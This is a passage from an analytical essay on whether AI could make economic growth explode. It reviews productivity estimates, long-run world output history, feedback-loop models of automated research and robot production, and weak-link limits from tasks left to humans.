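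Anthropic's estimate is at the optimistic end. It bases its time savings on conversations with its AI model Claude, and *AI Economics* (2026) compares it with Acemoglu's. Anthropic finds that people do tasks 9 to 12 times faster with Claude, which saves about 90% of labour time, while Acemoglu assumes a saving of 27% of labour cost. Anthropic also does not reduce its total to account for tasks that are unprofitable to automate, as Acemoglu does. Using Anthropic's time saving in Acemoglu's calculation and removing that reduction would multiply his result about 14-fold, to roughly one percentage point a year. This is probably too high for the models it describes, because people choose to use Claude where it helps most, and may spend time afterwards checking and correcting its work.

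The estimates range from under 0.1 points a year to about 1.3, mostly because economists make different assumptions about adoption, profitability and savings. Their assumptions about what AI can do differ much less, since they hold its abilities near those of models from 2023 to 2025. Several of the exposure figures are based on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and were already out of date when METR published its three-hour result for software tasks in May 2026.

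These estimates therefore do not test the rapid-transformation view, which is about AI that can do most or all human work. If AI did the exposed 20% of tasks for free, costs would fall by a fifth and output could rise by a quarter. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 points to annual growth, and then the boost would end. Automating a fifth of the economy's tasks cannot produce sustained growth of 30% a year, whatever one assumes about profits or savings.

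The calculations also mostly leave out the possibility that AI will speed up research. Aghion and Bunel say the gains they estimate will probably be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Acemoglu sets aside large effects on science because he thinks they are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while excluding the most important ones. His assumption may have been reasonable for a ten-year estimate based on the AI of 2023, but it is a poor basis for predicting the economy of 2050 or 2075, because faster research is the main reason some economists think growth could accelerate.

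## What long-run economic history suggests

Many people who expect rapid transformation think the record of steady US growth, which begins in 1870, starts too late. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year or less for most of the time since farming began, and has grown by more than 3% a year in recent decades. Income per person now rises by about 2% a year in the richest countries. By De Long's figures, the world average rose by less than 0.01% a year before 1800. A forecaster in 1700 who relied on past growth would have thought 2% absurd. So 2% is not a natural limit, and whatever sped growth up before might do so again.

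### Twelve thousand years of world output

The table gives the lowest and highest of De Long's three estimates of world output, in billions of 1990 dollars. Most of the population figures come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), which De Long also used. The 2019 output figure and the growth rate leading up to it come from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that row's date to the next.

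| Year | World output | Output growth per year | Population (millions) | Population growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.4–1.4 | 0.004–0.007% | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000 BC | 0.5–1.9 | 0.06% | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC | 6–24 | 0.11–0.12% | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1 | 19–69 | 0.04–0.06% | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 30–131 | 0.09–0.10% | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 49–218 | 0.37–0.45% | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 175–650 | 1.2–1.9% | 900 | 0.6% |
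| 1900 | 1,100–2,050 | 1.9–2.7% | 1,625 | 0.9% |
| 1950 | 4,100–5,400 | 4.9–5.6% | 2,516 | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 12,100–13,900 | 3.4–4.1% | 3,693 | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 38,300–41,000 | 3.7% | 6,272 | – |
| 2019 | 73,600 | – | – | – |

The three estimates agree closely on growth rates for early periods, but only because they use the same population figures. Nobody recorded ancient incomes, so De Long estimated them from population growth, using a relationship he found between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War: world population grew faster when average income was higher. One of his alternative series holds income constant before 1500. The output figures before 1500 are therefore largely derived from the population figures.

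Newer series don't solve the problem. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* relies on growth rates from the economic historian Angus Maddison for the centuries before 1820. The population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes admitting, half-jokingly, that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

### More people, more ideas

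Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a share of a Nobel Prize, explained the acceleration as a loop:

1. A larger population includes more people who are clever or lucky enough to invent something.
2. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more inventors.
3. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
4. More food supports more people, and the population grows until the average person is again close to subsistence. The loop then starts over with more inventors.

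Kremer's simplest model needs only a few equations. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A × pᵅ

where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Population adjusts until income per person, Y/p, is back at a fixed level, ȳ. That gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

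growth rate of A = g × p

Here g is research productivity per person. Since population depends on technology, combining the equations gives

growth rate of p = g/(1−α) × p

In the model, a population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. This growth is faster than exponential and would reach infinity at a finite date. The model applies to the world as a whole or to regions cut off from each other, but not to a single country that shares ideas with others. Belgium, for example, can be rich with few inventors because it uses ideas from around the world.

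Kremer found that, over the past million years, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. He also considered whether technology might have accelerated independently of population. To match the ancient figures, technology's growth rate would have had to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

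His most interesting test, which doesn't depend on ancient growth rates, compares regions that were separated when the ice age ended. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced furthest by 1500, and they did. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia. Tasmania came fourth, as its people had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island came last, and its inhabitants had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of getting this order would be 1 in 120.

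But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also gets the size of some gaps wrong, predicting about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, when even a low estimate is 0.36. The ranking makes the population loop plausible but is weak evidence for Kremer's exact equation.

### Why the loop ended

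In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, which was last month. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by about half.

Kremer's fuller model includes this reversal. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than population can grow. At first, richer families raise more surviving children. Beyond some level of income they have fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on each child's education. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

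More output then stops leading to more people. If discoveries also get harder to make, the long-run growth rate of technology in Kremer's model is proportional to population growth, so technological progress eventually nearly stops if the population stops growing. The theory that best explains the ancient acceleration therefore implies that growth will slow from here, unless something else increases the amount of research.

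### Fitting the past and extending the curve

Robin Hanson and David Roodman both fitted mathematical models to world output and extended them into the future. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides history into a few long eras, or "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. A faster mode eventually takes over from a slower one. The table shows his preferred version of the model.

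| Mode | Time for output to double | Equivalent yearly growth | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | about 2020 |

This model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which went to infinity in 2004. Hanson estimated that if the next change of mode resembled earlier ones, it could come within a century, and output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A doubling every two weeks would multiply output by about 67 million in a year.

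These numbers are much less precise than they look. Hanson extrapolated from only three speed-ups, and for one of them he compared the spread of human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. When he used past growth modes to estimate when the industrial one would end, he got 1976 and 1996, both already past. His model implied that growth would keep rising toward 12% a year as industry took over. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

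Roodman fitted one continuous process to output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the idea informally as

growth rate of y = s × yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s is a constant, and δ stands for steady influences such as machines wearing out. B determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is above zero, growth is super-exponential, and without shocks a growing economy would reach infinite output in finite time. Shocks such as a plague or an early invention can affect everything that follows.

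Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring δ, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds an increase of roughly 40% to 70%, but it also uses De Long's data, so it does not independently confirm Roodman's estimate. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, but this assumes that the model has the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

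He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will matter more as the economy grows, such as the time people take to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in his simulation shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that growth is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. It could jump again, most plausibly because of AI, or it could crash. He also says he doesn't know whether most technological progress is still to come.

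Roodman bases his case on standard growth theory as well as a fitted curve. In that theory, an economy uses some of its output to make more inputs, such as machines, skills and technology. If all inputs double, including technology, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and machines and each produces twice as much. If the economy invests the same share of this larger output, its inputs triple in the next generation and output rises ninefold. Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain than this acceleration. Economists usually produce steady growth in their models by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

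Whether this process runs away depends on which inputs the economy can make more of. In Roodman's model it does so if

sum of αᵢ × (1 + φᵢ/(1 − φₐ)) > 1

The sum covers every input that grows when people invest more output in it. For each input, αᵢ is its weight in production and φᵢ is the effect of better technology on the return to investing in it. For technology itself, that effect is φₐ, which is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. Roodman estimates φₐ at about −3, using US data from Bloom and colleagues. With his illustrative values for everything else, the sum is about 1.15, so growth can keep accelerating even though ideas are getting harder to find.

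But that total counts population among the inputs that grow as the economy gets richer. Without population, the total falls to about 0.86, and steady growth becomes possible. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the prediction depends heavily on a link between output and births that no longer holds. Without that link, an explosion would require a substitute for extra people, which AI might provide.

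### Whether growth accelerated continuously

The estimates for ancient times partly depend on the theory they are used to test. De Long assumed that population growth reflected income, and historians often guess at ancient populations from how many people they think the farming of the time could feed. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones seem to have had a different theory in mind, that population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. Filling gaps in the record by assuming constant growth would also tend to hide a continuous acceleration.

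That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Small errors can also reverse the trend. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in AD 1 was 1.5 times his estimate, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed.

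Garfinkel concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), De Long seems to agree about the importance of that period. He places the great rupture in the long nineteenth century and suspects that people may never again see such profound change so quickly.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but argued that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best data. He added that a model with several separate eras has more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit less impressive. The table supports his claim about acceleration, since growth rose in every period from 1500 to 1970, but one long transition from farming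 to industry would produce much the same pattern.

The results of Roodman's own tests fit jumps better than a smooth curve. For 1820, 1870 and 1913, actual output was higher than at least 90% of the outcomes his model predicted from earlier data. In his reply to Garfinkel, he says growth may well accelerate in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of these episodes are in the past. He also argues that jumps offer little reassurance, since Hanson assumed them and predicted even faster future growth. That is true, but if industrialisation was the only large jump the data can establish, nobody can estimate how often such jumps occur from that one case.

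### The slowdown since 1970

World output grew by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1970 and has grown more slowly since. On Roodman's curve, the annual growth rate is roughly 1 / (0.55 × years left until 2047), which gives about 9% this year, three times the actual rate. His model also overestimated output at each of its last four data points, from 1990 on.

Roodman replies that growth has slowed before, and that a burst of innovation followed each time. The recent slowdown has lasted about fifty years, which is short in a record of twelve thousand. But many earlier setbacks came from plagues, invasions and wars, and people recovered from them. Population growth has recently fallen because people became richer, as Kremer pointed out in 1993, and there is no reason to expect it to recover. The recent slowdown is therefore stronger evidence against the curve than a medieval one would be.

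The steadiness of US growth gives Roodman a better argument. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept rising at much the same pace, which a simple population loop can't explain. The temporary boosts from schooling and research that Jones describes probably offset the slower population growth, so the historical record doesn't guarantee that growth will stay at 2% either.

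The dates that Hanson and Roodman derived deserve almost no weight as forecasts. The acceleration in growth is much better established, because no plausible correction to the ancient figures would bring them close to modern growth rates. At least part of that acceleration was plausibly caused by a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. The loop stopped working when higher incomes began to lead to smaller families.

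## How automating research and production could accelerate growth

The main economic argument for rapid transformation is that machines could drive growth the way a rising population once did. People stopped having more children as they grew richer, but companies still buy more machines when they earn more. If machines could do people's work, higher output would pay for more machines, which would raise output again or make further discoveries.

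### Machines that build machines

Economists use "capital" to mean machines, buildings and software. Today capital and labour depend on each other, since a builder with one driver gains little from a second excavator. Capital accumulates as output grows, but the number of workers doesn't grow with it, so workers are the scarce input. Growth in income per person therefore relies on technology that makes each worker more productive.

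Trammell and Korinek examine what happens once machines can replace workers completely. In the simplest case, output is

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the number of machines, L is the fixed number of workers, and A and B are the output of each machine and each worker. As machines accumulate, workers produce only a tiny fraction of the total, and output becomes almost proportional to the number of machines. Doubling the machines then roughly doubles output, including the output of new machines.

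How fast this goes depends on how much people reinvest. If they put a share s of output into new machines, and a share d of the existing machines wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = sA − d

If a machine in a fully automated economy produces 40% of its own value in a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of machines wear out, the economy grows by 5% a year. If a machine instead produces its full value in a year, people invest 40% of output, and 10% of machines wear out, growth is 30%. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because the machines must also reproduce themselves quickly.

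In both examples A stays constant, so growth is exponential. If technology also raises A, growth becomes super-exponential. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. People might save less as they grew richer, but under standard assumptions about saving, the decline would be too slow to stop the acceleration.

The loop can also start in only part of the economy. If machines replace workers in making other machines but not in making what consumers buy, the number of machines can still grow rapidly. Consumption could grow slowly, because it would still depend on human labour.

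Land and raw materials are an obvious obstacle, since nobody can build more of them. In one version of the model, Trammell and Korinek give such resources a fixed share of income. With a constant population, the long-run growth rate is then

growth rate of output = growth rate of TFP ÷ (1 − a)

where a is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can accumulate. At present a is about 33%, capital's share, so each point of TFP growth produces 1.5 points of output growth. If machines take over all human work and natural resources keep 5% of income, a rises to 95% and the multiplier to 20. With TFP growth of 0.9% a year, the US average since 1987, output would grow by 18% a year. Fixed resources rule out super-exponential growth in this version, but growth is still more than ten times faster than before.

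A resource essential to production would be a harder limit and would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that isn't noticeably rising, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

They also argue that full automation doesn't require a sudden fall in the price of robots. If engineers can build machines that do all human work at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines cheaper than workers. This is a reason to expect rapid growth at some point, but it provides little basis for predicting when. If a machine costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace and wages rise by 2% a year, firms will wait about 116 years before switching. If the cost of the machine also falls by 5% a year, they will wait about 32.

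### Why AI that improves itself need not explode

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone has less certain effects than automating production, because better ideas may keep getting harder to find. The simplest model has one technology, AI software. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research on software, then

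growth rate of A = c × A ÷ A^β

The first A represents the number of AI researchers, which rises in step with efficiency. A^β represents the difficulty of the research, and c is a constant that covers everything else, including a fixed supply of chips. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. When A rises by 1%, researchers need β% more effort to achieve the next 1%.

Self-improvement can produce a slowdown, steady growth or an explosion, depending on β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 2, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers but makes further progress four times harder, so the AI keeps improving but its growth rate halves. If β is 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. If β is 0.5, each doubling makes progress only 41% harder, so the growth rate rises by 41%, and efficiency in the equation becomes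 infinite at a finite date.

### The condition for explosive growth

The number of AI systems doing research also grows when chips improve and when a richer economy buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

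Without the economic loop, the condition for software and chips amounts to

f₁/β₁ + f₂/β₂ > 1

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of software and chip research that AI does, and β₁ and β₂ measure diminishing returns in each. To see why, suppose that the total capacity of AI researchers grows by 1%. Research effort in a sector then grows by only f%, because the people who do the rest of the work have not multiplied. Growth of f% in effort supports growth of f/β% in the sector's technology. Advances in software and chips both add to AI research capacity, so the two terms add up. If they total more than 1%, each trip around the loop produces more growth than the one before.

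The paper sets β at 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for research overall. The last figure is close to the 3.2 implied by the formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The figure for chips is low because chip research has been very productive. The 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which gives a ratio of about 0.2.

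| What AI automates | Software term | Chip term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research and nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00, exactly at the threshold |
| 20% of chip research and nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and chip research | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 13% of every sector | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.78, with the rest from general research and the economic loop |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, but crossing one doesn't mean growth is fast. With a single technology, a total of 1.02 would raise the growth rate by only about 1% with each doubling, so an economy could pass the threshold and still look ordinary for decades.

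The thresholds also depend on what counts as automating a share of research. Engineers have used software to lay out and test chips for many years, but chip progress did not accelerate, probably because the tasks left to people limited its pace. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years of full automation of software research, which has not happened yet. The software and chip terms alone total 1.25, well above the threshold. The simulation extends recent trends in AI progress but uses values of β that researchers estimated from much slower past progress. If discoveries get harder more quickly at high levels of technology, the explosion will slow or end early.

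### Three loops in AI development

Forethought, where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, has studied what would happen if AI did all the work of improving AI. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. For each, they estimate r, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does all the research, r equals 1/β, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

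| Loop | What AI does | Estimate of r | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, training methods and data | around 1 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | about 4 | about 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips and chip factories, using robots | above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Both | the sum of the two | about 75% |
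| All three | The whole supply chain | the sum of all three | about 90% |

The estimate of r for chip technology relies heavily on judgement. Past data give an r of about 5, but that counts all inputs to chip research, including equipment. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which reduces r to 3. Better chips let developers train more capable AI as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. The researchers then lower it to 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone. If r is 3, AI would have to do about a third of chip research to reach the explosion threshold through chips alone, or a quarter of software and chip research together.

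The chip production loop works like Trammell and Korinek's model of production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is at least 1 unless raw materials run short. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1.

The probabilities describe whether progress would speed up after full automation. They don't cover how fast or how far it would go, and they don't account for regulation or any decision to slow down. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the work a rough research note and say the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three loops will be weak if people are already close to the limit of what intelligence can contribute to research. These shared weaknesses help explain why the combined probabilities aren't higher. If the loops were independent, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the software and chip technology loops would be strong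 enough by itself, and a 97% chance that at least one of all three would be.

### Whether better software is enough

Software is the fastest feedback loop because developers can improve an algorithm without building anything physical. The evidence about it is also the most evenly balanced. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips needs both, because efficiency gains alone don't let AI do new tasks, and even AI that can do every task must become more efficient to do more work on the same chips.

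The efficiency estimate compares growth in AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the number of researchers at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. At these rates, efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of researchers (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A value above 1 means acceleration.

For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and software improvements account for an estimated 46% of its growth. Each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work it could not do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1, but the interval is again wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, which may not represent research projects that last for months or years.

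Tadepalli then drew values for all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating this as a probability, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The most important unknown is how fast efficiency improves. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

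Other estimates of the return to software research also fall on both sides of 1:

| Type of software | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Programs for linear optimisation problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 |
| AI efficiency in Tadepalli's calculation | 1.07 |

The figure for language models is the most relevant of the older ones and the most favourable to an explosion. But all these calculations can overstate researchers' contribution, because AI companies have also rapidly expanded the computing power they use for experiments. Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, and in a software explosion the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the supply of chips stayed the same.

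*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew at the same rate and contributed as much to progress as researchers did, a rough calculation puts growth in total research input at about 3.3-fold a year, which lowers Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to 0.78. With the chip supply fixed, AI could multiply only half of that input, so the effective return would be 0.39 and progress would slow down.

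This assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If they can do so easily, the return is higher, and if they can't do so at all, progress stalls sooner. Tadepalli notes that studies of AI companies have reached both conclusions, and his own model leaves the problem out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow for it in their range of 0.5 to 2. Their 50% chance of acceleration is therefore reasonable, given that the evidence is too weak to favour either side. Making more chips would allow more experiments, but then the explosion would no longer depend on software alone.

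### How long each round takes

Equations like those above assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next, but Ord points out that a real feedback loop takes time to complete. A developer's AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months. Replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord proves that, however large the improvement from each round of the loop, a singularity is possible only if the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough.

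He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, first in two years, then in one, then in six months and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than six months, however, speed never becomes infinite.

Transformation could still be rapid even if each round has a minimum time. With a minimum of six months, computer speed would double twice a year, or grow by 300% annually. If every round had to take two years, there would be no acceleration. It is therefore more useful to ask how short the slowest essential steps can become than whether the equations contain a singularity. Ord thinks AI progress may be super-exponential while the rounds get shorter, then exponential but very fast, and finally plateau.

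The chip sector contributes a lot to the explosion condition because each increase in research effort has produced large improvements. Yet its rounds of improvement are among the slowest, since each new generation of chips needs new equipment and often new factories. The six-year simulation is therefore more convincing as a warning that progress could accelerate sharply than as a prediction of when it will.

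Ord also notes that many models of an intelligence explosion are about efficiency. They predict an enormous amount of AI labour, but that labour may not be good at everything. Like Narayanan, Ord thinks AI may do less well on tasks whose answers are hard to check, possibly even with unlimited computing power. Such tasks are a large part of running a company or a laboratory.

### From the laboratory to the factory

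For a software explosion to become an economic one, AI must also change how people make physical things. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to beat the best experts at remote work in the early 2030s, and that such AI could transform physical production within a year or two. It would direct human workers to build robots until it controlled enough of them to gather raw materials and to run and repair chip factories, so that AI could make more AI.

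Cotra said she was very uncertain about how hard the physical work would be, but she was encouraged that robotics is advancing through the same combination of large models and large datasets as other AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities, because AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January. That makes it more plausible that AI will automate remote work in the early 2030s, but it is much weaker evidence about robots.

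*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could expand physical production, proposes a similar sequence. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year using current physical technology. In the final stage, microscopic machines build things from their smallest parts.

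Researchers can use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly such a system would copy itself. They treat labour as free and calculate how fast all the industries together could produce more of everything they use. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes one such study, which found that the economy could double roughly every year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

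Existing economies could not grow nearly that fast. By the formula sA − d, growth of 100% a year requires machines that produce roughly their own value each year, even if people reinvest everything. In rich countries today, capital is worth several years of output. But much of that capital is housing and roads, and a robot economy would need less of both. It would also get more from the same equipment by running factories day and night. The estimate may therefore be right for a robot economy, but it describes how fast robots could multiply once they can do everything and leaves out the time needed to reach that point.

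Past surges in production suggest how fast robot production could grow. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* examines mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Similar surges would double production of four-legged robots every five to eight months and of more established types every 10 to 16 months. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

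In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra estimates that companies now make around 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, it would take 13 years to reach 100 million a year. If it doubled every five to eight months, it would take about five and a half to nine years. For a closed loop to exist within a year or two of expert-level AI, robot production would therefore have to be very large beforehand, or the loop would have to need far fewer robots. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel, so the robot industry may already be much larger by the early 2030s.

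The debate is about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening. Rapid growth is a less strict test because people could still help, but the obstacles are much the same.

Lee's main reason is experience with earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but most places still don't have the robots. Self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough for a taxi service. Lee also thinks today's robot hands are far less capable than human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force.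 A robot that breaks down every week would be too expensive for most jobs, even if it could do them.

Chip factories pose a further problem, because many of their workers know things that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out much of it by trial and error. She also thinks poor control software limits robots more than poor hardware does, in which case better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful.

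Cotra's reply is stronger for chip factories than for the rest of the supply chain. The shortage of AI chips already gives companies a reason to automate chip production, but the loop also depends on mines, power lines, repairs and thousands of components that earn less money. Lee thinks such jobs would still require tens of millions of people when AI could make all the high-level decisions. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these jobs together, much as the same training taught language models to write code, answer questions and hold conversations.

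The evidence on factories and robots supports a slower start than Cotra's one or two years, but it doesn't support a delay of many decades if AI masters controlling robots. Lee's median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, which puts the closed loop around 2075, the end of the period.

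## Whether the tasks left to humans would hold growth back

Timothy B. Lee doubts that robots could soon run an economy, because people would still have to do many ordinary jobs after AI had learned to do the rest. Several economists have included this kind of limit in growth models and find that a few slow tasks can hold back a whole economy even when machines do everything else at almost no cost.

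Suppose cooking and serving each account for half of a restaurant's costs. If a machine cooks ten times as much food but the waiters can't carry any more plates, the restaurant may serve hardly any more meals. It could still use some of the extra food, for example by letting customers collect their own meals. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

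A task that limits total output in this way is a weak link. Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993. It is often called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

### When every task is essential

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production with a standard formula:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and αᵢ is the importance of that task. If σ is 1 or more, infinite output of a single task makes total output infinite. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite as long as any task does. With σ at 0.5, the formula for the restaurant becomes

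meals = 1 ÷ (0.5/cooking + 0.5/serving)

If cooking and serving both start at 1, the restaurant produces 1. Ten times as much cooking raises output to 1.82 while serving stays at 1, and unlimited cooking raises it only to 2.

Spending follows the same logic, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Waiters become no more productive, but the restaurant must pay them enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so serving becomes expensive compared with cooking. In the example, a tenfold increase in cooking reduces its share of costs from 50% to 9%, and further improvements in cooking matter less and less. Charles Jones (2025) concludes that the limits on growth come from essential things that are hard to improve.

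Computers seem to fit this pattern. Computing power has grown enormously, but Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The fall in prices outweighed the increase in quantity.

Weak links can also benefit workers, because whoever does the scarce task earns more. In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do many things besides reading scans. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more.

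The size of σ matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, which also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. A value below 1 is therefore plausible. But people have more time to reorganise their work over 50 years than in most of the episodes these studies cover, so σ could be higher in the long run.

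### What partial automation could add

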